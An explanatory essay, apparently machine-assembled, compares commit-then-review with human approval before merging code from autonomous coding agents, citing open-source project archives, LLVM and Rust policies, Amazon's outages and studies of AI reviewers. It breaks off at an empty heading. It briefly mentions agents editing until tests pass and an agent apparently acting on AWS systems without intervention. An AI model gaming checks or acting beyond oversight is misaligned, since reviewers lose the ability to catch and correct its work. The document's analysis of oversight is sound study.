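# Commit-then-review and autonomous coding agents: whether its preconditions hold

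## How commit-then-review worked for human committers

Commit-then-review is a policy under which trusted developers add code to a project's shared codebase, and their colleagues read it afterwards and remove it if they object. The opposite policy, review-then-commit, requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it is added. The Apache web server project adopted commit-then-review in 1998, and several other large open-source projects used it for years. Most have since switched to review-then-commit, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), though experienced engineers still complain about how slow prior approval can be.

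Coding agents have reopened the question of when to review changes. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits a codebase, runs tests and submits the change with little or no human help. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, list Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the systems that now propose changes for users. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and a matched human baseline, across 2,807 repositories, between December 2024 and July 2025. Commit-then-review lets agents commit such changes without waiting for a person to approve each one. But it developed among people who read each other's mail every day, and it relied on facts about those people that nobody had much reason to state at the time.

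### One change under each policy

A version control system is a program that stores a codebase and its history. Committing or merging a change means adding it to the copy that everyone on the project shares. A committer is someone the project allows to do this directly; anyone else has to send the change to a committer. Developers show each other a change as a diff, which lists the lines it adds and removes. A patch is a diff offered for merging. On GitHub, a proposed change is a pull request, a page where people can discuss and check the differences before the merge, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains.

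One example is the bug fix described in a sample commit message in the Apache HTTP Server Project's guidelines. A request to a web server can declare the length of its content. The server read that number without checking whether the read had succeeded, so a request with an invalid length could crash the server. The fix added the check.

Under review-then-commit, as Apache practised it from 1995, the author made a diff and uploaded it to a shared machine. Someone called a vote, normally with a deadline at least three days away. Each voter applied the patch to a private copy of the server, checked for bad side effects, and mailed in a "+1" (yes) or a "-1" (no). A "-1" was a veto, and the voter had to explain it. The Apache HTTP Server Project's *Apache voting rules and guidelines* required three positive votes and no veto. A volunteer then built the next version with the patch in it, so any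 bug the patch fixed stayed in the shared code until that point.

Today, projects that review before merging do much the same with better tools. Under Apache Beam's *Committer Guide*, the author opens a pull request, automated tests run, a reviewer asks for revisions and then signals approval, often with "Looks good to me", and a committer merges. A committer may merge before review when, for example, a broken build is blocking everybody, but still has to open a pull request and seek a review.

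Under commit-then-review, the committer compiles the same fix, commits it without waiting for review, and carries on working. The version control system mails the diff to a list, and anyone on the list may read it and reply over the next hours. The other committers can also improve the fix with a further commit, or veto it. After a veto, the author must either correct the problem at once or revert the change with a new commit that undoes it. If nobody replies, the fix stays, because silence counts as assent. Apache developers call this lazy consensus.

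Silence therefore has opposite effects under the two policies. A patch that nobody looks at stays out under review-then-commit and stays in under commit-then-review. (Apache's early rules did allow a halfway form, in which 48 hours without a veto stood in for the three votes. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation that houses Apache's projects, now rules out lazy consensus for code wherever review-then-commit is in force.)

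### Why Apache stopped voting on every patch

Apache began in February 1995 with eight core developers, who combined their fixes to a web server that its original author no longer worked on. They lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Italy, they all had other jobs, and no manager made decisions for them. Voting by email suited them fairly well because a patch needed only three votes, so a developer could work on the project two or three days a week without holding up the others. When development sped up, however, votes became "a barrier and a frequent source of friction", according to *Shared Leadership in the Apache Project*, an insider's account of the project's methods.

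Roy Fielding, who had co-written the voting rules three years earlier, explained the change in *The Apache HTTP Server Project* (Fielding, 1998), a talk on what the developers had learned about working together. On a slide headed *Commit-then-Review 1998*, he listed "fragmentation of primary developer time", a "disjunct between reviews and working time", and an imbalance of contributions. The slide gives no more detail, but the first two problems are easy to picture. A volunteer might write a fix on a free evening, while the people who could vote on it were free on other days. By the time the third vote arrived, the author would be back at a paid job, and any work that depended on the fix would have been delayed too. The people who did most of the work would have felt these delays most.

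Fielding's remedy was to commit first and review from the logs, with lazy consensus "when consensus is likely". He was proposing to skip the vote only on changes that were likely to pass.

A change of tools made this practical. In 1996 the project had moved to CVS, an early version control system that gave all the developers one shared repository, and they arranged for a diff of every commit to be sent out by email. Greg Stein, an Apache committer, thought the emailed diffs essential. In *Apache process* (Stein, 1999), a message to Python's developers, he doubted that the scheme would work if people had to fetch the diffs themselves.

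The policy also covered less than its name suggests. Under the project's guidelines, "Ideas must be review-then-commit; patches can be commit-then-review." Doubtful changes, new features and large overhauls need discussion first, and a major change needs 48 hours' notice. A change to the meaning of an existing programming interface needs formal consensus, as does any change to an older version that the project still maintains. Stein's record fits the rule. He asked the group before adding a component called Expat, dealt with the objections, and then committed it. He also asked before adding a new programming interface, but he "just checked in" a couple of bug fixes.

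Whether changes needed review before they were committed depended on how close a release was. During early work on Apache 2.0, Stein reported, even large changes went in before review, and the developers planned to go back to prior review as the release came closer. Van Dinter's *The Different Development Modes* describes the same alternation on another Apache project. Before any release reached the public, Apache's developers tested the packaged version and voted on it. A bad commit to the development version could annoy other developers and users who ran the latest source, but it usually had to pass one more check before it reached an ordinary website.

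### The record from the archives

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence on how commit-then-review worked in practice. It covers the review policies of 25 successful projects, 19 from the top of an online catalogue and six chosen for their prominence. Nine of the projects it tabulates allowed commit-then-review, and all nine also used some kind of review before commit. By contrast, Mozilla and MySQL required two reviewers for every change, including those by core developers.

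Rigby and colleagues then examined the mailing lists and version control archives of the six prominent projects: Apache, the version control system Subversion, the operating systems Linux and FreeBSD, and the desktop environments KDE and Gnome. Linux does not use commit-then-review, and the researchers give no post-commit figures for Gnome, so the evidence on the policy comes from the other four.

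Every commit in the study triggers an automatic email, and the commit counts as reviewed if another developer replies. Commits without a reply are excluded from all later measurements, so the medians for experience, size and speed describe only the small minority of commits that received one.

| Project | Years of archive | Commits | Commits a day | Share that drew a reply | Monthly correlation of reviews with commits |
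|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 9.8 | 32,000 | about 9 | 8% | .80 |
| Subversion | 5.6 | 28,000 | about 14 | 8% | .73 |
| FreeBSD | 12 | 385,000 | about 88 | 6% | .82 |
| KDE | 5.6 | 565,000 | about 276 | 3% | .16 |

The daily rates are totals divided by the length of the archive, so they average out busy weeks. Apache's archive starts in 1996, two years before the date on Fielding's slide, so it probably includes some of the older practice.

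### Five conditions

Five conditions for safe commit-then-review stand out when the projects' rules are compared with their archives, although nobody on these projects listed them: authors had earned trust, they answered personally for their code, their changes were small, the changes were few enough for others to read, and the project could easily undo a bad one. The projects had written rules about trust, small changes and removing a vetoed change. Personal answerability was partly written down and largely custom. The low volume and the ease of removal are inferences from how the projects ran.

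Under Apache's guidelines, contributors earn trust before they become committers. The developers usually invite a contributor after more than six months of sustained, welcome work, and the project's managing committee must agree by consensus. Stein adds that the group also considered whether a candidate's temperament fitted. The archives support this account. Across the four projects, the median author of an answered commit had been on the mailing list for 558 to 1,269 days, compared with 275 to 564 days for patches reviewed before commit across all six projects.

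Committers who had put in all that time earned the right to judge their own work. The guidelines rely on them to have "a high degree of confidence in the change" and to decide which changes are doubtful enough to need discussion first. Someone who writes good code but misjudges which changes need discussion can still do damage. Time on a mailing list is only a rough proxy for this judgment. Rigby and colleagues found that an author's experience had almost no bearing on how many issues reviewers raised, and that doubling experience was associated with only a 0.7% increase in issues. This is weaker evidence against the value of experience than it looks, because the data leave out veterans whose commits all pass without comment.

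Accountability for a change started with the committer's name in the log. Under the Apache guidelines, committers are responsible even for the quality of third-party code they bring in. Anyone who vetoes a change must give its author a technical reason, and the Apache Software Foundation recommends in its glossary that the original committer revert the change, unless something urgent such as a broken build prevents it. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, asked Stein what would happen if he made a bogus change to a part of Apache he wasn't supposed to work on. Stein replied that no software restriction would stop him, that about 20 other people could easily revert it, and that the arrangement depended on mutual respect and "a social contract of behavior".

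Rigby and colleagues reprint a Subversion review that shows what commit-then-review was like. The reviewer points out that a variable will hold garbage after an error, and that another line tests for a kind of error that cannot occur there. The code's author answers "Oops", then "Double oops". Nobody had to find out who had written the code or whether that person still remembered the reasons for it.

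Rigby and colleagues report that a common policy in the projects they examined was that contributions must be small, independent and complete. Reviewers did not want half-finished work, or a bug fix mixed up with the re-indentation of a large file. Among commits that received a reply, the median number of lines added or deleted was between 12 and 35, depending on the project, and the 75th percentile was between 46 and 137. Patches reviewed before commit were about the same size, with medians of 11 to 32 lines. Small changes therefore seem to be a requirement of this style of email review as a whole, rather than of commit-then-review in particular. Increasing a change from 17 lines to 34 added 1.8 hours to its review and raised the number of issues under discussion by 12%.

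No rule capped the number of commits, but volume was limited because committers were few and had other jobs. Apache's 32,000 commits over 9.8 years come to about 9 a day, few enough for an interested volunteer to at least skim. FreeBSD's 385,000 over 12 years come to about 88 a day, so developers there must have divided up the reviewing. Developers on these projects told interviewers that they specialised in one part of a large system and reviewed mainly within it.

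In a median month, 16 people took part in 18 post-commit reviews on Apache. Each review typically involved one person, but the most active reviewers took part in 72% of them. The median time from a commit to the first reply was between 1.9 and 4.0 hours, and three quarters of first replies came within 9.4 to 12.8 hours. Rob Hartill, one of Apache's developers, wrote on the mailing list in January 1998 that colleagues were catching hard-to-spot typos within hours of a commit.

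For defects that reviewers caught, the time from commit to first reply is a fair estimate of exposure time, which is how long a defective change stays in the shared code or in use before someone finds it. Only 2 to 3% of the issues raised in replies to commit emails came up more than a week after the commit. This figure excludes bugs that every reader missed, such as one that a user reports through the bug tracker a year later.

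The right to demand that a change be undone was strong. Under Apache's rules, nobody can overrule a veto, and a vetoed change stays out of every public release until the objector withdraws the veto. Rigby and colleagues did not count reverts or measure the effort they took, so the evidence that reverts were easy is circumstantial. The change was usually small and independent, so it could be removed whole; the guide for Apache Beam's committers likewise calls the commit the smallest unit of easy rollback. The change was also a few hours old, so little other code depended on it yet. A revert restores only the code, but most of the time the change was on an unreleased development line, where there was seldom much else to restore.

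### Commits that drew no reply

Between 92 and 94% of commits on Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD got no reply. Rigby and colleagues interpret this optimistically. Open-source developers by convention write only when they have something to add, so a reply suggests that a reader found a possible problem, and a successful project should have few of those. If they are right, other developers looked at nearly every commit and objected to 6 to 8% of them.

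Silence after a commit may have meant that reviewers had read it and found no problems, since core developers were supposed to review all commits under project policies. But a commit that three people read and liked looks the same in an email archive as one that nobody opened, and some evidence from the same projects suggests that silence can mean neglect. On FreeBSD, 66% of patches posted for prior review drew no response, against 3% on Subversion. Developers said in interviews that they would rather ignore patches that don't interest them than rush a review. Ignoring a patch that awaits approval is harmless because the patch isn't committed, but if developers treated commits the same way, some code stayed in the project unread.

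People on the projects had the same worry, and one Apache developer feared that the policy would decay into "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of commits each month with the number that drew a reply. Commits with replies rose in busy months, with a correlation of .80 on Apache, .73 on Subversion and .82 on FreeBSD. If reviewers had already been reading as much as they could, that number would have stayed flat. They conclude that commit-then-review continues to work as commits increase, but caution that the question needs more work.

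The correlations are good evidence that reviewers did not reach their capacity at the commit volumes they met, but not of what share of commits anyone read. If colleagues had read a random half of the commits every month, the correlation would have been just as high. The two numbers would also tend to move together because the committers on these projects were the reviewers, so each new committer was also a new reader.

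Rigby and colleagues note in a footnote that they removed one month from the Subversion data before calculating its correlation. That month had 1,400 commits and only 26 reviews, a reply rate of under 2% on a project that averaged 8%. They don't explain the month, which could have been a mechanical import of files that needed no reading. But it is the only month they single out in which commits ran far ahead of replies, so it bears on what happens when commits increase and the number of reviewers doesn't.

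KDE is the exception among the four projects. Only 3% of its commits received a reply, and the correlation with volume was .16. KDE is a large family of related projects, and Rigby and colleagues suggest that some of them did not practise commit-then-review. Part of KDE's review also took place in web-based tools that the mailing lists don't capture. KDE's results therefore don't show whether the policy works or fails at 276 commits a day. All six projects were also large, mature and successful when the study began, so the sample would have excluded any project that adopted commit-then-review and failed.

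On every project in the study that used both policies, post-commit reviews raised fewer issues than pre-commit reviews. With Apache's pre-commit reviews as the common baseline, the gap was 22 percentage points on KDE, 25 on Apache, 36 on FreeBSD and 54 on Subversion. These figures come from a statistical model that controls for the experience of author and reviewer, the size of the change and the number of reviewers. An "issue" is any place where a reviewer inserted a comment in the quoted diff, so the count includes questions and false alarms.

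Committers may have followed the rules and kept their doubtful changes for prior review, so the changes that went straight in had fewer problems. Or people may read less closely once the code is already in and no change is waiting for their approval. The archives are consistent with both explanations. The Apache Software Foundation's glossary is closer to the second, warning that commit-then-review may let more bugs through because nobody has to review anything.

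## The case for human approval before agent code is merged

In principle, requiring approval before merge removes the risk that nobody reads a change, because an unread change is not merged. When a coding agent writes the change, a person still decides whether to merge it. GitHub defends this arrangement, and the LLVM compiler project and the Rust programming language project each have a version of it in their rules.

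### What approval offers

If a reviewer catches a defect before the merge, its exposure time is zero, because no colleague builds on the faulty code and no user runs it. Apache's post-commit reviewers typically sent their first reply within two to four hours, a delay that did little harm on an unreleased development line. At a company that sends every merge straight to its customers, a few hours could be long enough for a faulty change to charge people the wrong amount or delete records that a revert would not restore.

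Review also spreads knowledge of the code. The Code-Review Policy of LLVM, a large open-source collection of compilers, encourages even non-experts to review, on the grounds that a project suffers in the long run if only a few people understand one of its components. This reason is arguably stronger when an agent writes the code. When one person writes a change and another reviews it, at least two people understand it. If an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it, and without review there may be nobody who does.

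The teaching benefit of review carries over less well to agent code. A reviewer's comments normally teach the author, and GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes pull request threads as "team classrooms". But if the author is an agent, or a person who pastes each comment into one, the reviewer spends time on comments that no colleague learns from.

GitHub's post, apparently from 2025, argues that the developer who hits "Merge" is accountable for code that a model partly wrote. Agentic tools still send their work through the pull request, so nothing ships until "a person is willing to own it". How far one person can answer for an agent's work is a separate question, but requiring approval first means that a named person has taken responsibility for the change before it can do any damage. GitHub sells Copilot, which both writes and reviews code, so it has a commercial reason to tell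 customers that agents' output is safely checked before it is merged.

The value of an approval depends on what the approver means by it. David Blaikie, an LLVM developer, proposed a demanding standard in a 2019 exchange recorded in Hähnle (2019), in *[RFC] High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*. He considered approving a patch roughly equivalent to the statement "I would be comfortable committing this code myself with post-commit review". On this view, the approver gives the author the trust a committer would have, but only for one change. This suits agents quite well, since the agent doesn't need to be trusted as a committer itself.

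The approver should also be independent. Apache Ambari, a tool for managing clusters of servers, belongs to the same foundation as the web server but has a stricter policy. Its *How to Commit* requires review before normal changes are committed, bars authors from approving their own pull requests, and requires the reviewer to be an independent committer who knows the affected area. Passing the automated tests isn't enough: "A green check is evidence, not a substitute for technical review." The rules don't mention AI, but the warning fits agents, which can keep editing until the tests pass.

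Ambari's rule is awkward to apply when a developer gives an agent a task and then approves the pull request that the agent opens. The author and the approver have different accounts, yet the developer chose the task, perhaps suggested the approach, and wants the result merged. In a similar case, where a contributor submits code that other people wrote, LLVM does not count an approval from an author or co-author. A project that applied this rule and treated the developer as a co-author of the agent's change would need a second person to approve it.

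### How LLVM treats people and agents

LLVM is a useful test case because it lets trusted developers commit some patches before review. They must get significant patches reviewed first, but they may commit smaller patches, or patches to components they own, before review if the community is likely to agree with them. They must then respond promptly to comments, and revert a patch if someone raises a concern that would have delayed the commit.

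Under an older version of its Developer Policy, LLVM relied on developers to skip prior review only when they were confident, because "most people do the right thing most of the time". The policy still required somebody to review every patch afterwards, because otherwise everyone would assume that someone else would do it.

The project has not extended this trust to agents. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, was still discussing a draft AI policy with reviewers in January. The project's governing council accepted the policy, and the LLVM Project Council's *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* cites broad community support. LLVM's current AI Tool Use Policy lets contributors use any tool they like, but "there must be a human in the loop". Contributors must read everything a large language model (LLM) produces for them before asking others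 to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and names GitHub's @claude agent as an example. It also bans review tools that publish comments no person has checked.

LLVM's stated reason has more to do with reviewers' time than with defects. It calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth. Before LLMs, maintainers often reviewed whatever arrived, because posting a patch showed that somebody might become a long-term contributor. An agent's patch is much weaker evidence of that. Human approval therefore protects LLVM's codebase only if there are enough willing reviewers, and the project is still debating how to organise them. LLVM Weekly *#662* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Kleckner proposed a separate team of reviewers,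 initially made up of the existing committers. Another developer, Tanya Lattner, worried that the plan might not encourage people to review.

LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that repairs Bazel build files. Bazel is a program that builds software from source files, and it needs an up-to-date list of which parts of the code depend on which. Most LLVM contributors don't use Bazel and may break its files without noticing. Google does, and its engineers were repairing the files by hand several times a day. In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, a public request for comments, they proposed automating the repairs.

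The bot watches for a build that has just started to fail. It first runs a conventional tool that adds missing dependencies. If the build still fails, the bot gives an AI agent the problem and the commit that caused it, builds the suggested fix locally, and repeats until the build succeeds or the bot reaches a limit. It then opens a pull request, which a Bazel maintainer reviews and merges. The agent can edit only the Bazel directory. In a trial, the AI produced fixes for about 85% of the breakages from 1 November to 15 December 2025. More than 80% of the fixes were identical to the ones people had made, and some of the others added harmless but unnecessary dependencies.

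Several developers objected to the Bazel fixer bot. One wanted a person to submit each fix, as the draft policy then required. Another asked who would own the code and thought that reviewing the pull requests would burden the community. The bot's supporters replied that the people who wanted it would also review its work, noting that a few Google employees had done over 85% of the reviews on the last 500 closed Bazel pull requests. The council approved the bot, and the LLVM Project Council's reply to *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* says that a human is still in the loop, that the reviewers accept responsibility, and that the decision is "not a precedent".

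Under the general policy, the person in the loop is the contributor, who reads the code before anyone else has to. Under the exception for the Bazel bot, nobody reads the code before the reviewer does, so the reviewer's approval is the only human check.

| Source of the change | Can it enter LLVM before a second person reviews it? | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted developer, small patch or own component | Yes | The developer, who wrote it |
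| The same developer using an AI tool | Apparently yes | The developer, who must read all of it |
| Autonomous agent | No, the policy bans it | None |
| AI bot for Bazel files | No, it may only open a pull request | A Bazel maintainer |
| Conventional script for another build system's files | Yes, it pushes directly to the main branch | None |

The second row is an inference from the two policies together, since the AI policy does not withdraw the right to commit a small patch before review. The last row comes from the Bazel proposal, which cites the script as a precedent for giving a bot write access. The script translates one set of build files into another, and LLVM lets it commit without approval. So LLVM accepts some automated commits that nobody has read. The script applies fixed rules that people can check once, while a language model's next fix may be a different kind of change from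 its last.

The Rust project requires a person's involvement even earlier. Five of its teams have adopted an LLM policy for the main repository. Nelson (2026), who first drafted it, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that polish no longer indicates effort or understanding, and that easier code-writing has worsened an existing shortage of review time. Under the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors must find a reviewer who volunteers for the pull request before they write any code with an LLM. They must also write the description of the change themselves, along with any code on which Rust's safety guarantees depend. A reviewer who has agreed in advance seems less likely to approve a change without careful review, but the rule also means that most agent code will not be reviewed unless somebody wants it.

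### Amazon after its outages

Amazon added checks after outages that press reports linked to AI, but it disputes the link. The first was at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and called the event "extremely limited". The Stack reported that Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

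In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an early version of a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also draws on the *Financial Times*.

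Amazon says the claim about new approval requirements is false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's denial is compatible with the rest of the reporting, because the company could have slowed all changes to its critical systems without a special rule for AI. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote to staff about "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme that covers about 335 critical systems.

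Either way, the episode is weak evidence that approval works. It shows that managers turned to more review when the website kept failing. A reviewer might have stopped the engineer who trusted the old wiki, but only if the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Requiring a person to approve every change does not guarantee that a person examines each one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens in practice. It covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents from AIDev, a public dataset of such pull requests on GitHub, and includes only repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

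To compare agents with people, the researchers turned to repositories that contained pull requests by both. Review was much more common there.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI agents only | 58% | 53% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: by both | 34% | 22% |
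| Visible human participation, out of all pull requests | 30% | 31% |

The 71% includes reviews by programs as well as people. In more than half of the reviewed cases, every comment on the agent's code came from a program. The same was true of human-written code, and people took part in about 30% of pull requests whether an agent or a person had written them. These repositories had little visible human review to begin with, so they do not seem to have abandoned it specifically for agents.

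People commented differently on agents' pull requests than on those written by people. On human-written pull requests, 94% of the human comments were what Duma and colleagues call human review. On agents' pull requests the share was 66%, and another 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error. Across all the pull requests in each group, there were about 43 human review comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. Both figures overstate the amount of substantive review, because the category includes "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), "thanks" and reminders to rerun the tests. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism but couldn't do so reliably.

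An instruction to an agent can come from careful reading. For example, someone who tells an agent to handle an empty list has probably found a defect. But a reviewer who steers the work is becoming its co-author, which weakens the independence that Ambari's rule is meant to protect.

We can't determine from these figures how much agent code entered these projects unread. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer may have read the code closely and approved it without commenting. An unanswered commit email at Apache is ambiguous in the same way. The study also did not separate merged pull requests from rejected ones, or control for size and difficulty.

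A GitHub post based on interviews with developers is more favourable. It reports that reviewers "grilled" model-written changes as hard as human-written ones. That may be true of changes that people chose to review, but the developers were talking to a company about its own product, and the post gives no sample size.

### Whether an AI reviewer can stand in

Those who accept AI review reply that it finds faults people miss. This is plausible for some kinds of fault, because a program doesn't lose concentration partway through a long, repetitive change. GitHub considers language models already good at mechanical checks, such as whether the code uses every argument, and at recognising familiar patterns, such as code that lets an attacker inject database commands. It reports that developers who ran a Copilot review before opening a pull request cut the later back-and-forth by about a third.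 It still leaves people to choose between designs, mentor colleagues, and decide whether to build a feature.

Other vendors make stronger claims. Qodo, which sells AI review, surveyed 609 developers in 2025. According to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026), 81% of those who used review agents saw quality improve, and 80% of pull requests got no human comments once the agents were switched on. The second number could mean that the agents had dealt with everything worth raising, or that people had stopped looking.

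Chowdhury and Ferdous tested the optimistic reading, also using AIDev data, by comparing the outcomes of agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, against 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Part of the gap comes from pull requests that were still open; among those with a final decision, the rates were 56% and 76%. When both people and agents had commented, projects merged 61 to 68%, and the rate differed little between discussions dominated by people and those dominated by agents.

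The merge rate doesn't measure how many defects a reviewer catches, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show that AI reviewers do worse work, though the researchers largely conclude that they do. The rate would fall if a reviewer correctly exposed every bad change, and it might rise if the reviewer praised everything. People also choose what to review, and they presumably comment more on changes they want. A pull request that no human reviewed may be one that nobody needed, and it would then have gone unmerged under any reviewer.

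Another difficulty is that some of the 127 merges in the "agents only" group may have had human approval. The sample consists of pull requests with review comments, and the researchers took each one's status from the reviews that contained those comments. If a person approved a change without commenting on the code, the approval would not appear, and the pull request would still count as reviewed by agents alone.

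For their second test, the researchers took the 98 agent-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging and calculated what share of the comments on each contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. For 60% of these pull requests, the share was 30% or less. They conclude that noisy comments contributed to the failures. But they did not calculate the same shares for merged pull requests, where the comments might have been just as noisy. In addition, the agent with the most closed pull requests was GitHub's Advanced Security bot, which posts the results of security scans, so the test does not separately measure the language models that vendors now recommend as reviewers.

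An earlier analysis they cite comes closer to measuring usefulness. Developers acted on 60% of human review comments, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. Developers may wrongly ignore some good advice from agents, but a reviewer whose comments they mostly ignore isn't stopping many defects before the merge.

Even an AI reviewer that writes excellent comments may miss the same defects as the coding agent. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that review agents often check code from the same provider's coding agent, and they mention a risk of "closed-loop biases", though they don't test for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent's first draft contains 100 defects, and the agent finds and fixes 90 of them before it opens a pull request. Suppose also that two reviewers would each catch 90% of a random set of defects. A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated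 to the agent's would leave 1 of the remaining 10 defects, while a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the agent would leave all 10, because the agent has already fixed the ones that reviewer could find.

The chance that a defect gets past both the author and the reviewer is the chance that the author misses it, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it *given that the author did*. The reviewer's average miss rate equals the second number only if the two fail independently.

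Whether a second run of the same model repeats the first run's mistake probably depends on the cause. If the agent left out a check for an empty list, a second run may well catch the omission, because it reads the code afresh and only has to review it. This would explain GitHub's remark that language models are good at catching the sorts of mistakes that language models make. But if the agent misinterpreted what the customer wanted, or learned outdated information about a library function in training, the second run is likely to share the error and judge the code correct.

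The hypothesis is easy to test in principle. Researchers could collect defects that an agent's own checks missed and that later came to light, then give the original changes to the same model, a model from another company, and experienced developers to review. If all three perform equally on defects from other sources, but the original model does markedly worse on its own, the blind spot is real. Human reviewers are also only partly independent of the agent. Someone who starts from the agent's confident description of its change may accept the agent's misunderstanding, which is a good reason for Rust's ban on LLM-written descriptions.

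### What would justify the wait

The fair comparison for approval is with the same person reading the same change after the merge. The reading time is then equal under both policies and drops out. What remains is the harm that approval prevents and the delay it causes. Approval is worth the wait if

*p × c × (h + r) > w*

where *p* is the share of agent changes that contain a defect the tests missed, *c* is the share of those defects that the reader catches, *h* is the average harm such a defect would do between the merge and its discovery, *r* is the cost of reverting it, and *w* is the average cost of making a change wait.

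Suppose that 4% of changes are defective in this sense and that readers catch half of the defects. Approval then stops two bad changes in every hundred. If each wait costs $20, a hundred waits cost $2,000, and approval pays for itself when a caught defect would have cost more than $1,000 in damage and repair. A defect in a payment system would easily cost that much, but one in a documentation page probably wouldn't. The case for approval is stronger if people read more carefully when a change is waiting for them, as the larger number of issues in Apache's pre-commit reviews might suggest. If the alternative is a policy under which nobody reads most changes, the reviewer's time would count as a cost too.

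The most important number here is *c*, which can't be worked out from merge rates or comment counts. A company could measure it by planting known defects in a small share of agents' pull requests, without telling approvers which ones, and blocking the merge if the approver missed the defect. It could also randomly assign low-risk changes to approval before merge or review after merge, then count the defects users later reported in each group. Random assignment would deal with the main weakness of the GitHub studies, which is that people chose what to review.

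LLVM could use the reviews of its Bazel bot's fixes to assess what human approval adds, without running an experiment. Every fix the bot proposes has already passed a build, so anything the maintainers change or reject is something the automatic check missed. If they merge several hundred fixes in a row unchanged, human approval is adding little beyond delay, at least for trivial edits to build files. If they regularly send fixes back, the reviews would show which faults a passing build misses and how often a person finds them.

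## The case for merging agent code before a human reads it

Requiring approval before merge is justified when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Those who want to merge agents' code before human review argue that delay now does more harm, because agents produce changes faster than people can read them, and that faults do less, because agents can also repair them quickly.

### Why waiting became expensive

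The argument starts with how fast agents write code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. The team, which began with three engineers, directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which produced about a million lines in five months. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

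Human reading hasn't sped up to match. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that at Assembled, which sells customer support software, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. There were many more pull requests, and they were 2.5 times as large. Some engineers had dozens waiting in a single stack, where each change builds on the one before it, so a delay to the first holds up the rest.

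Advocates add that the reviews people were waiting for often achieved little. Before the web hosting company Vercel changed its rules, people approved over half of the pull requests in its largest codebase without commenting, and 18% in under five minutes, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* points out that people had approved all of the product changes that caused the company's past outages. This second point proves little, because if every change needs a person's approval, people will have approved every bad one that got through, and the outages they prevented leave no record.

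The last step in the argument is that a team can repair bad code after merging it. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," though he thinks the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes. If no human reads the code before the merge, tests must catch most faults by then, monitoring must detect the others in use, and the team must be able to fix or remove a bad change quickly. At Intercom, merged code reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, and the engineer who shipped it is expected to watch it run and be ready to roll it back.

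This argument is stronger when the problem is delay than when it is a shortage of readers. Merging first means nobody has to wait for review, but if people still read every change, the reading takes as long as before. Suppose agents merge 50 changes a day and the team can read 30. The backlog grows by 20 every working day and reaches 1,000 after ten weeks. Apache's developers had enough readers in 1998, but they were often busy when a change needed review, and deferring review solved that problem. A team with too few readers has to leave some code unread by people, whether it schedules review before or after merging.

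### Three practices

People use "merging without human review" for three different practices. The first is deferred review, which is commit-then-review. The second is AI approval, where a program instead of a person approves or rejects the change, and nobody plans to read it afterwards. This is review-then-commit with a different reviewer. Third, some teams plan no human code review at any stage and rely on checking how the software behaves.

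If a fault gets past the automated checks, deferred review still gives a person a planned opportunity to find it. Without that review, the fault stays until an alarm goes off, a user complains or somebody happens to work on the same code.

A team whose rules require human approval can also drift into relying on an AI reviewer's approval without changing those rules. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* passes on anecdotes about developers who simply approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments.

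### OpenAI's review after the merge

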